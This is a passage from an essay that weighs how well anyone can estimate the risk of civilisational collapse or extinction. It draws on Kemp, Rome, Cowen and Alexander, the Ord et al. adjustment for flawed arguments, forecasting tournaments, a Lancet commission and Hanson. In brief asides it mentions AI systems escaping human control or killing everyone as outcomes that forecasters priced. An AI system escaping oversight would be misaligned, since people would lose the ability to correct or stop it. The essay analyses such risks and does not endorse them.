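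Kemp's reviewers mostly admire his history and doubt his account of the future. Stephen Riggins, in Peace Magazine, thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm done by inequality. Riggins also points out that Kemp contradicts his own claim that the modern world is "simply an intensification of the past". The Irish Times reviewer finds the book "just a little too sure of itself" and its remedies vague. A reviewer excerpted in Book Marks' *Goliath's Curse* notes that Kemp admits the first section, on the distant past, contains a lot of educated guesswork.

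Riggins also reports that the book puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at between 20 and 50 per cent. The average lifespans of fallen states cannot support this estimate on their own, because they give a similar figure (21 to 38 per cent over 75 years) only if we count every coup and conquest as a collapse. Supporting an estimate this high requires arguments from present dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change, which Kemp does discuss, but those arguments depend much less on the fallen states.

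### Rome and a global industrial society

The fall of Rome is the favourite comparison, and the eastern half of the empire provides a partial control. The last western emperor lost his throne in 476, but the eastern half, with its capital at Constantinople, lasted until 1453. A cause that affected both halves alike cannot by itself explain why only the western half fell in the fifth century.

The eastern Roman Empire outlasted the western one by almost a thousand years, which weakens some popular explanations of the west's fall. One is that the throne was too insecure. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count of 43 violent deaths among 69 emperors, but eastern emperors also faced plots and revolts. Both halves also had rich landowners and Christianity. The east was luckier in its geography. Egypt, one of its richest provinces, was out of reach of the peoples crossing the Rhine and Danube,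 while the west lost the wealthy provinces of North Africa to the Vandals. With less tax revenue, the western government could pay fewer soldiers, so it lost even more taxpaying land.

The table takes some causes that historians have proposed for the western collapse and asks whether they could bring down a global industrial society.

| Proposed cause in the west | Present-day counterpart | Does it carry over? |
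|---|---|---|
| Invasion from outside | Wars between states | No, since a global society has no outside, but wars within it could be far more destructive |
| Generals fighting for the throne | Coups and civil wars | To single states, as there is no world throne |
| Great wealth in few hands | The same | Yes, though the east survived it for centuries |
| Lost provinces, then a weaker army | Lost supplies of fuel or fertiliser, then failing farms and factories | Yes, in a new form |
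| Epidemics | Diseases that spread by air travel | In part, because medicine is far better but diseases travel faster |
| Poor harvests | Several farming regions failing at once | In part, because trade can make up for a local failure but not a worldwide one |

Resilience quotes a calculation that inequality in the late western empire was three quarters of the theoretical maximum, at which one person would own everything beyond what the others need to survive. That is extreme, but we can't tell how much it mattered without the same figure for the eastern empire in the same years.

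Rome is also no guide to dangers that the Romans did not face. A solar storm strong enough to burn out modern power grids would have lit up the sky for a Roman farmer but done him no harm. Someone who compares us with Rome could therefore overestimate the danger from invaders and underestimate the danger from our own inventions.

The western collapse was also incomplete. Trade shrank and the city of Rome lost most of its people, but the Church kept Latin and writing in use, and Roman law and literature outlasted the state. If our civilisation collapsed as Rome's did, hundreds of millions of people might die, but the collapse still might not be an existential catastrophe.

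### Five historians in 1925

On 24 May 1925, the New York Times Magazine asked five well-known historians whether the fate of Greece and Rome awaited the modern West. *Railways and Civilisation* (1925), an editorial published a few weeks later in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, gives the questions: whether people can forecast the future by analogies drawn from the past, whether the destruction of European civilisation is conceivable, and whether the development of science will promote or avert it.

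The historians disagreed about forecasting by analogy. Ernest Barker and the Egyptologist Flinders Petrie accepted it with qualifications, G. M. Trevelyan and Alfred Zimmern rejected it, and J. Holland Rose declined to answer because he thought it unwise and even dangerous to dogmatise about such questions.

Several of them were still confident that civilisation would survive. According to Sunday Magazine's *Will Our Civilization Survive?*, Barker could not imagine anything but a change of climate, such as a new ice age, destroying modern civilisation. Trevelyan thought a local catastrophe like the Gothic invasions of Rome was much less likely to end civilisation because it "is now spread so widely over the globe", and that if it perished in Europe it would probably survive in America. Rose thought modern civilisation was more broadly based than Egypt or Greece had been and had "powers of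 recovery far greater than they ever possessed".

Trevelyan said that we cannot forecast by analogy, yet he compared the modern world with Rome. He used the comparison to look for a difference that would prevent a cause of Rome's fall from operating today, which is a more modest use of history than predicting that the same thing will happen again.

The Second World War tested his confidence 14 years later. It killed tens of millions of people in Europe and ruined many of its cities. But much of the industrial world lay outside the fighting, and with American aid western Europe was producing more by the early 1950s than it had before the war. Civilisation's wide spread and its ability to recover both mattered, much as Trevelyan and Rose had expected.

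The five also agreed that the greatest danger was the abuse of science, which Eugene Bagger, the journalist who ran the survey, summed up as "science in the service of competitive nationalism". Twenty years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Long-range missiles then weakened Trevelyan's argument, because a single war could now destroy cities in Europe and America on the same day. He had allowed for this by saying that civilisation would survive in America "unless and until the same causes destroyed it" there too. Barker had made an exception for changes in climate. Sunday Magazine points out that the climate has warmed since he wrote, with 2024 the hottest year on record, but he would be wrong only if something other than climate had destroyed civilisation.

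Civilisation's survival is only weak evidence that the optimists were right. Like the years without nuclear war, it counts mainly against people who thought disaster likely. It favours a forecast of a 99 per cent chance of survival over a forecast of 90 per cent by a ratio of 1.1 to 1.

### Help from elsewhere and trouble from elsewhere

Trevelyan assumed that trouble in one place would stay there while help came from another. Kemp thinks this is no longer true. A 2026 review of his book in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun explains that when a Goliath fell in the past, societies in other regions carried on fairly intact. Kemp argues that fossil fuel companies, armies, banks and digital platforms now form a single global Goliath, so its fall could threaten everyone.

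In a hypothetical world of ten unconnected regions, each with a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in a given century, the chance that at least one collapses is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10), and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. Suppose instead that trade and aid cut each region's own risk to 1 per cent, but that any collapse spreads to all the others. The chance that at least one region collapses falls to just under 10 per cent (1 − 0.99^10), but that is now also the chance that all ten collapse.

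The average number of regional collapses per century is almost the same in both worlds, 1 in the first and 0.96 in the second. But the first world almost always has regions left to help the others recover, while the second has nearly a one in ten chance of losing every region. The second would also look safer for a long time, because it has a 90 per cent chance of a century without any collapse, compared with 35 per cent for the first. A century without collapse in a connected world is therefore poor evidence that the world is safe from a global one.

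The real world is somewhere between the two. In an article that Resilience quotes, Kemp and his colleagues cite Covid-19 and the 2007–2008 financial crisis as shocks that spread through international connections, and suggest that instability in a superpower could set off a chain of failures across borders. Both shocks reached nearly every country, but neither caused a general collapse. In the pandemic, the same connections also allowed researchers to share the virus's genetic sequence and develop vaccines within a year.

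Connections also help only if people use them. The Press credited steam engines with conquering famine in India. But in 1943, with the railways still running, famine killed millions of people in Bengal, in part because the wartime authorities were slow to send food.

A collapse would become an existential catastrophe only if something prevented recovery. Kemp compares civilisation to a ladder whose rungs break off once people have climbed them, so a fall from high up could be fatal. People who have spent their lives in an industrial economy may not know how to plough with oxen, and miners have already taken much of the most accessible metal and coal.

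The end of the Bronze Age shows how much recovery can depend on outsiders. After the palaces of Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries, and when they began again they used an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians, a trading people from what is now Lebanon. After a global collapse, there would be no outsiders to learn from. But people in the Americas invented farming, cities and writing without any help from Europe or Asia, so recovery doesn't always need a neighbour's help. Survivors in many places would also have books and machines, which the first builders of cities lacked, and could learn from them if they could still read and take the machines apart.

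## Whether the chance of doom can be estimated at all

Failed warnings, fallen states and our own survival each give us some idea of how much danger we are in. The economist Tyler Cowen takes a different lesson from history, which is that people at the start of a great change have never known where it would lead. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog he co-writes, he argues roughly as follows:

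1. Nobody can predict the long-term or even medium-term results of a radical new technology. At the start of printing, and again at the start of fossil fuels, nobody had any real idea of what would follow.
2. AI is a radical new technology.
3. So every specific account of where AI will lead is unlikely to be right, including the accounts that end in extinction.

Cowen asks whether anyone in 1450, reasoning in any way, could have foreseen what printing would do. His question resembles the earlier-date test, but it tests forecasters instead of a single argument. If nobody could have foreseen the effects of printing, finding a better argument won't help us either.

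Cowen explains why so many clever people disagree with him by adding the premise that destroying is easier than creating, and also easier to describe. Nobody can supply the thousands of details in a true account of how billions of people will adapt to a new machine, but a story in which the machine kills them can be very short. He concludes that the longer people argue about an open future, the more pessimistic they become. He is especially suspicious of nine-part arguments built on newly invented concepts.

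If he is right about this, we learn little when a thoughtful person argues herself into expecting doom. Suppose that long argument convinces 60 people in 100 if doom is likely and 50 in 100 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so hearing that she is convinced should raise a 10 per cent credence to only about 12 per cent. Her reasons might still be good, but we would have to examine them ourselves. Cowen advises against that because he thinks "arguing back" on the pessimists' terms is a mistake.

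His history is slightly oversimplified. In the mid-1480s Berthold von Henneberg, the archbishop of Mainz, ordered the censorship of translated books because he feared how ordinary readers would interpret religious texts. This was about thirty years after Gutenberg printed his Bible in the same city and about thirty years before Luther's protest. The archbishop had noticed a real danger to his Church, though he did not foresee the wars of religion or the scientific revolution.

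Cowen also departs from agnosticism when he expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is a forecast about the long-term results of a radical technology. His case for going ahead depends partly on a separate claim that the decades of American dominance and slow technological change are ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

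Cowen mentions the philosopher Karl Popper only in passing, but Popper had a deeper version of the argument. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that we cannot predict the course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and we cannot predict by scientific methods what we will come to know. If we could work out today what someone will discover in 2050, we would already have discovered it.

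In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. The astronomer Martin Rees had given civilisation about an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Deutsch counts this as prophecy, because the outcome depends on knowledge that people have yet to create.

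Deutsch also thinks that prophecy is biased towards pessimism, though for a different reason from Cowen's. We can often foresee a problem from what we already know, but we can't know the solution until somebody finds it. When he was a student, a colleague told him that colour television was doomed because its screens needed europium, a rare element, to produce red. Manufacturers later switched to screens that worked differently. Someone could have correctly listed every known source of europium and still been wrong about television.

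However, new knowledge creates dangers as well as remedies, and Deutsch accepts that solving problems leads to new ones. A careful forecaster in 1900 would have left nuclear weapons off her list of threats, so her estimate for the following century would have been too low. Popper's argument therefore makes an estimate of doom less reliable, but it does not show that the estimate is too high unless we have some reason to think that remedies will arrive faster than dangers.

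Popper said that his argument does not rule out every social prediction, and that we can still test an economic theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. "If nobody finds a substitute, the europium will run out" is a prediction of this kind, and so is "A comet will hit the Earth in six months unless someone deflects it." Six months is short enough that we can be fairly sure which inventions people won't have by then. A forecast for 2100 leaves much more time for inventions that nobody has thought of.

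### Whether not knowing makes us safe

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. As a counterexample, he imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what was going to happen.

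Alexander suggests that if Cowen's argument isn't this fallacy, it could be that inventions hardly ever kill everyone, so we should assume that AI won't unless someone has strong evidence that it will. He answers that a pessimist can choose a different reference class. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming. But by his count, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and the older species has always disappeared. By Laplace's rule, the chance of doom is about 1 per cent based on the inventions (1/102) and 93 per cent based on the species (13/14).

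Neither reference class is very good. The first is biased because survivors will always find that no invention has killed everyone. The second is a poor comparison because *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus* or have any chance to make it safe. Alexander offers the second class only to show that the choice of base rate needs an argument, which Cowen does not give.

Counting the futures AI could lead to doesn't tell us how likely doom is. Alexander takes Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are "distant" to mean that there are a hundred possible futures, doom is one of them, and so its chance is 1 per cent. But the starship's crew might be traders, missionaries or scientists, and thinking of more harmless professions for them wouldn't make us any safer. Any one detailed story is unlikely, but many different stories could end in doom. If there were 20 independent ways for a technology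 to destroy civilisation, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18 per cent.

The last possibility he considers is a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. He compares it to doctors early in the Covid-19 pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

Alexander's rule for ignorance has a weakness too. He says if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50 per cent. That is reasonable for nonsense words, where we have no more reason to believe the statement than its denial. But if we know nothing about a technology and list its outcomes as doom and no doom, the rule gives doom 50 per cent. If we list them as doom, decline, stagnation and prosperity, treating each alike gives doom 25 per cent.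 Alexander rejected this kind of counting when he discussed the starship.

We can't derive a probability of doom, high or low, from our ignorance of the future. That ignorance is an equally good reason to distrust a forecaster who is 99 per cent sure of doom and one who is 99.99 per cent sure of safety. It is a much weaker objection to Alexander, who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent and so isn't claiming to see the future very clearly.

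### One failure or the whole future

Cowen's examples are about a technology's whole effect on history. To forecast that for printing, someone in 1450 would have had to foresee the Reformation, modern science and Mao's *Little Red Book*. Forecasting one particular failure requires far less knowledge. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge can say that the bridge will probably fall within ten years without knowing what the town will look like by then.

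In 1896, more than a century into the age of steam, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about five or six degrees. Modern estimates are lower, but he was right that it would cause warming. He also thought that the warming would take many centuries and that people in cold countries would enjoy it. He understood the mechanism well enough to predict one consequence of burning coal, but not when it would happen or how much it would matter.

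*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those about the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the shuttle broke up in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers advised against launching because the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. They had no large statistical trials to cite. The paper argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice and may have bad results.

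The comparison supports the view that we can forecast a failure without good statistics. But the engineers knew more than people who warn about AI do. Shuttles had flown 24 times, and engineers had found damage to the seals from earlier flights. *Big Bang, Low Bar* calls the difference between the cases one of degree, but the difference is large, and it makes the probability that the argument itself is wrong matter much more.

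### Allowing for a faulty argument

An expert who calculates a risk gives the probability that it will happen if her reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

P(doom) = P(doom if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(doom if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

An argument is sound here if its theory and model are good enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct. Any of the three can fail. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory didn't include radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of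 software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues' main example is a reassuring safety analysis from 1999 of RHIC, a collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Before physicists started the collider, some people feared that it could create a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. The analysis put the chance of this below 2 in a billion for each year of running. It had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues suppose that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, which would give the whole argument a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed.

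We also need the chance of disaster if it is flawed. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in a similar example. Putting that into the formula gives

P(disaster) = (0.000000002 × 0.997) + (0.001 × 0.003) ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million each year. That is 1,500 times the published bound, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If a disaster did happen, it would almost certainly be because the physicists had made a mistake.

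The assumed error rates are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another part of the case for the collider's safety turned out to be flawed. It relied on the survival of the Earth and Moon under cosmic rays as evidence that such collisions are harmless, and RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this argument for the selection effect.

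Their correction made the risk look even smaller, though, at less than 1 in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so we also need to know how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed, and nobody has a good way of estimating that. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues instead calculate how low that probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If we would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

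A much smaller published number would barely have changed the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10^-40 that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Replacing 2 in a billion with 10^-40 in the calculation above still gives about 3 in a million.

A second argument does help if it could succeed even if the first failed. Mangano and Steven Giddings published one of this kind in 2008. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would be dangerous only if they lost their electric charge, which was unlikely. They also argued that if black holes did survive and lose their charge, astronomers would already have noticed dense stars being destroyed. If each of these three arguments had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of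 all three failing would be 1 in a million.

Ord and colleagues argue that this method would not forbid everything, even though no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reason that nobody has described a way for a pencil to do it, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that the paper is wrong and published figures should be taken at face value, a published risk of 1 in a billion that their method would raise to 1 in a million should still rise to about 1 in 10 million.

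The same formula works in the opposite direction for an alarming argument. Suppose that doom is 95 per cent likely if all nine parts of the argument Cowen jokes about are right, and 5 per cent likely otherwise. The second column of the table shows the probability that all nine are right, which is the product of the nine parts' probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier parts are right.

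| Chance that each part is right | Chance that the argument is sound | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 87% |
| 95% | 63% | 62% |
| 90% | 39% | 40% |
| 80% | 13% | 17% |

Someone who gives each part of the argument a 90 per cent chance of being true should therefore give doom only a 40 per cent chance. People who talk as if doom were nearly certain have usually not multiplied these probabilities. But someone more doubtful, who gives each part an 80 per cent chance, should still give doom a 17 per cent chance, which few would call negligible.

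The multiplication can also make doom look less likely than it is. If something else could take the place of part six, doom doesn't need all nine parts, and the conclusion can survive a mistake in that one. A critic can make any forecast look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Anyone using the formula should ask what would happen if each step were wrong, and use the answers to estimate the chance of doom given that the argument is unsound.

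Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong changes extreme estimates a lot and moderate ones very little. In the collider case it multiplied the risk by 1,500, while in the third row of the table it cut the chance of doom by more than half, from 95 per cent to 40. An estimate of 10 per cent based on a mixture of considerations may not change at all.

### What panels of forecasters produce

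If no single argument is reliable enough, we might ask many people and combine their answers. The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts took part. Superforecasters are people who have consistently predicted events more accurately than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the institute's founders, popularised the idea.

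The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams over several months and tried to persuade each other in writing. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000. These were the median answers for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
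| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered disease | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts' figures are higher in every row, by a factor of about two for catastrophe and a hundred for an engineered disease. This may be partly because people who already worry about extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or so, where the assumption that things will go on much as before is usually right. That habit would mislead them badly if something new were coming.

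Months of discussion barely brought the two groups closer together. The superforecasters spent a summer reading the experts' reasons and were not persuaded, which is some evidence against Cowen's claim that long argument makes people pessimistic. However, they were arguing for prizes with people who disagreed with them, and Cowen may be thinking of people who argue mainly with those who already agree.

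Nobody could reward a participant for being right about extinction. The organisers paid some prizes for predicting what the other participants would say, which encourages people to consider the range of opinion but can't show whether any of it is correct.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. The superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Across four questions about AI's performance on tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. This happened in July 2025.

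The outcome on that question favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. The same ratio doesn't apply to their forecasts of extinction, because someone can be right that AI will improve quickly but wrong about whether it will kill anyone. The institute found no clear connection between participants' short-term accuracy and how much danger they expected by 2100.

The wording of a survey question can also affect the estimates people give. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. When they asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked other respondents how likely this was to happen because people failed to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions and many chose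 round numbers, which may explain some of the gap, but the result suggests that a vivid cause makes an outcome seem more likely.

Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, has described a much larger effect among members of the public. Asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage, they typically gave a few per cent. Others first saw a list of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "one in so many". Their typical answer was less than one in ten million. Most of us have no feel for the difference between 1 per cent and 0.001 per cent, so the way the question is presented can determine the answer. Experts are probably harder to sway, but we should be slow to read much into the difference between 0.4 and 3 per cent.

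Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, had spoken a year earlier of a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 per cent. Amodei's phrase, unlike Hubinger's, could also cover a dictatorship or a collapse, and it sets no date. An average of the three figures would therefore not estimate the chance of any specific outcome.

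### Seventeen threats to health

Woolhouse wanted to compare von Foerster's forecast with the report that lists 17 catastrophic threats. A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* presented that report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Christopher Murray, one of the commission's two chairs, directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a University of Washington centre that measures the world's burden of disease.

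The institute used historical data from 204 countries and territories, and the commission considered hundreds of possible threats. According to HealthStat, a Greek news site, a threat counted as catastrophic only if it could cause the loss of at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100, there was enough data to model it, and governments could do something about it. For each threat, the commission modelled a better future and a worse one, and treated the difference between them as the preventable loss.

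The unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Covid-19 caused about half a billion of them. Anderson puts the preventable loss from obesity at 23 billion. Correio do Estado's *Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à saúde humana* gives 10.4 billion for the malicious use of AI, 9.35 billion for nuclear war, along with 133 million deaths, and 1.89 billion for climate change.

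The commission judged that only nuclear war and the malicious use of AI have "extinction potential". A nuclear war could cause a worldwide famine, and someone could use AI to design biological weapons. Natalia Kanem, the other chair, said the two pose a "non-zero risk" of extinction this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes a warning that the likelihood of both "remains low" but that either would be an apocalypse. The commission accepted that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory kill everyone, but left them out because it considered them too unlikely before 2100.

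"Extinction potential" therefore describes how bad an event could be, not whether it will happen. Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* points out that the commission doesn't predict either event. Saying that the chance is "non-zero" is also a very weak claim, since the same is true of asteroids.

The commission did quote probabilities for extinction caused by AI, but these were the 0.4 and 3 per cent from the 2022 tournament, shown in the table above. Participants gave those answers before the release of ChatGPT, and the later check showed that they had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The figures also don't estimate the threat on the commission's list, which is malicious use, because the tournament's question covered extinction caused by AI in any way, including accidents and systems that escape human control.

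CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the commission found "wide divergence" among forecasters on AI, and that the estimate of healthy years lost is theoretical because there has never been a global malicious AI event. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that there be enough data to model each threat, since the data on AI are largely opinions rather than measurements like those of weight and health used for obesity.

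The expected loss from extinction depends heavily on whose estimate of the risk one uses. As a rough calculation, if eight billion people each lost 40 years of healthy life, the total loss would be 320 billion years. The superforecasters' 0.4 per cent gives an expected loss of about 1.3 billion years, less than the commission's figure for climate change, while the experts' 3 per cent gives 9.6 billion, five times the commission's figure. Both totals leave out everyone who would have been born after 2100, the loss that mattered most to Parfit.

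The same expected death toll can also come from different probabilities. An expected loss of 133 million lives could mean that 133 million people will certainly die, or that there is a 2 per cent chance of 6.65 billion deaths. Losing 133 million people would make this a terrible century, but losing 6.65 billion, though it probably wouldn't happen, would come close to ending civilisation. Anyone making the comparison Woolhouse asks for would need to know those probabilities.

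### What could count as a track record

Waiting until 2100 would not tell us who was right. The chance that humanity survives AI is 99.6 per cent if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 per cent is correct, and 97 per cent if the experts' estimate of 3 per cent is correct. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. To separate the two figures, we would need many similar risks. If there were 100 independent ones and none led to disaster, that would favour the lower figure by about 14 to 1 (0.996^100 against 0.97^100).

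Ord and colleagues suggest checking estimates of extinction risk against smaller disasters, since some of the methods behind them also predict how often smaller disasters of the same kind will happen. A model of asteroid impacts, for example, implies a rate for small ones, which astronomers can count. If a model of engineered diseases implied one outbreak with a thousand deaths every five years, and 20 years passed without any, we would have good reason to distrust its figure for extinction too. The check is weaker if small and total disasters happen in different ways. For example, small accidents with AI could be common whether or not AI could ever kill everyone.

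Forecasters can also predict when the steps leading to doom will happen. Someone who expects a chain of five events to cause catastrophe in 2050 can say which of them should have happened by 2030. Von Foerster's predicted growth rates would have failed such a test by the late 1970s. Here too, passing the test is weaker evidence for a forecast than failing it is against, because optimists often expect the early steps as well.

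Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation independently, and having a "red" team argue for the danger against a "blue" team that tries to be objective. Neither method produces a track record, but both reduce the chance of an undetected mistake, which made up nearly all of the risk in the collider example.

We can't tell from this whether the chance of extinction from AI is nearer the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent or the experts' 3 per cent, but some decisions don't depend on the answer. Ord and colleagues used an illustrative risk limit of about 1.5 in 10 million for the Large Hadron Collider, and even the superforecasters' figure is more than 25,000 times higher. By that standard, either figure would justify a great deal of work on safety. The difference matters more if someone proposes to stop a technology altogether. Cowen thinks AI could help protect us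 from other catastrophes. If giving it up raised the risk from those by 1 percentage point, the superforecasters' figure would count against stopping and the experts' figure in favour.

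## Ancestors and descendants as judges of what counts as doom

The superforecasters and experts disagreed about how likely extinction is, but nobody needed to ask them whether it would be bad. It is harder to judge a future in which our descendants are numerous, healthy and content but live by values we would find repellent. A forecaster can't tell us whether to call that doom, but we can ask what people in another era would think, either an ancestor shown our world or a descendant looking back at it.

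### Fear of AI and fear of the future

The economist Robin Hanson expects accelerating cultural change to give our descendants values very unlike ours, with or without AI, so he thinks that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future in general. His argument against acting on that fear has three steps:

1. If people in the past had understood what changes were coming, most of them would have voted against most of those changes.
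2. The changes were good on the whole.
3. So our horror at our descendants' values is a poor reason to stop them.

Step 1 is a historical claim about hypothetical votes. Step 2 is a moral claim that Hanson states only as a condition, and he leaves step 3 implicit. His prediction about our descendants rests partly on the history of cultural change and partly on a forecast that change will speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

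The forecast extends a past acceleration, so it is open to the same objection that defeated von Foerster's. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Lantz, paraphrases several debates in which Hanson defends his view. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, but took 1,000 years to double a few hundred years ago and a quarter of a million years 20,000 years ago. By these figures, growth has already sped up about 250-fold and then almost 70-fold. Another fiftyfold speed-up would make the economy double in less than four months. Two earlier accelerations make a third conceivable, but they don't show that it will come within a century.

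The speed of change matters because it determines who has to live with the result. In one of the debates, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that people can accept a change of 1 per cent per generation, even if the eventual result is very different. If we could measure values that way, half of our values would be gone after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years. At fifty times that speed, it would take about 35 years, and people would grow old among strangers who outnumbered and overpowered them.

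For step 1, Hanson's main example is nuclear energy. He says that fifty years ago the public thought it saw a nuclear future unusually clearly, and in effect voted against it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that if people could have seen the world they were turning down, they would have recognised it as good. If he is right, people rejected a future they had pictured vividly but wrongly, which is a different failing from rejecting one they understood.

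### A villager of 1300

Step 1 is easier to assess with a particular person in mind. Suppose we show our world to a devout woman from an English village in 1300. We can only guess at her reactions, because a medieval mind is hard to imagine. She would surely be glad that nearly every child now lives to grow up, but she might hate how values have changed. Hanson suggests separating such changes in values from gains in power, such as better medicine.

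The table sorts some objections she might make. Several resemble items on a list Hanson gave Mowshowitz of things our ancestors would hold against us. Many people today would give the verdicts shown.

| Her objection | A common verdict today |
|---|---|
| Nobody punishes heretics | Mistaken |
| Wives do not obey their husbands | Mistaken |
| The rich throw food away while others starve | We share it |
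| People lay waste to forests and rivers | We share it |
| Old people die among strangers | We share it |
| Neighbours have no common faith or feast days | A real loss |
| Nobody prays for the village's dead | A real loss |

We think she is wrong about heretics partly because we disagree with her about the facts. She believes that a heretic can lead her children to hell, which would be a good reason to stop him if it were true. Her objection might disappear if she lost the belief. Mowshowitz expects many ancient objections to disappear in this way. People often worshipped a god for practical reasons, such as a good harvest, and he thinks they would stop objecting to the loss of worship once they saw that they could have the harvest without it. Hanson replies that most people don't think of their attitudes to family, war or death as means to anything else. The villager may think that people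 owe God worship whatever the harvest is like.

People today would also disagree about which of an ancestor's reactions are mistaken. A devout Catholic would share her grief that so few people pray, while an atheist might call that grief a mistake.

The size of her loss depends on how broadly we describe what she valued. Hanson makes this point with music. Someone might not mind losing a favourite song if people still liked hip hop, or losing hip hop if people still liked music, or even losing music if people still enjoyed something equally complex and difficult. Similarly, the villager might want us to keep her parish's own chants, or the Latin Mass, or any worship of God, or just some shared feeling of awe. Almost everything she cared about has gone on the narrowest description, though most of it survives on the broadest. It bothers Hanson that he knows no principle for deciding how broad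 the description should be. The AI researcher Katja Grace, debating him, answers that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. But anyone who predicts doom through changing values has to say which values they mean, and how broadly they define them.

So the villager's horror at our world doesn't show that our world is bad. If people would be horrified at first sight by 99 per cent of bad distant futures and 90 per cent of good ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.1. Someone who thought a future equally likely to be good or bad, and then learned that it horrified people at first sight, should raise their probability that it is bad from 50 to 52 per cent. Horror that lasted after people had understood the new world and argued with its inhabitants would be stronger evidence. If it lasted in 80 per cent of the bad cases and 20 per cent of the good ones, the probability should rise from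 50 to 80 per cent.

### When the winners approve

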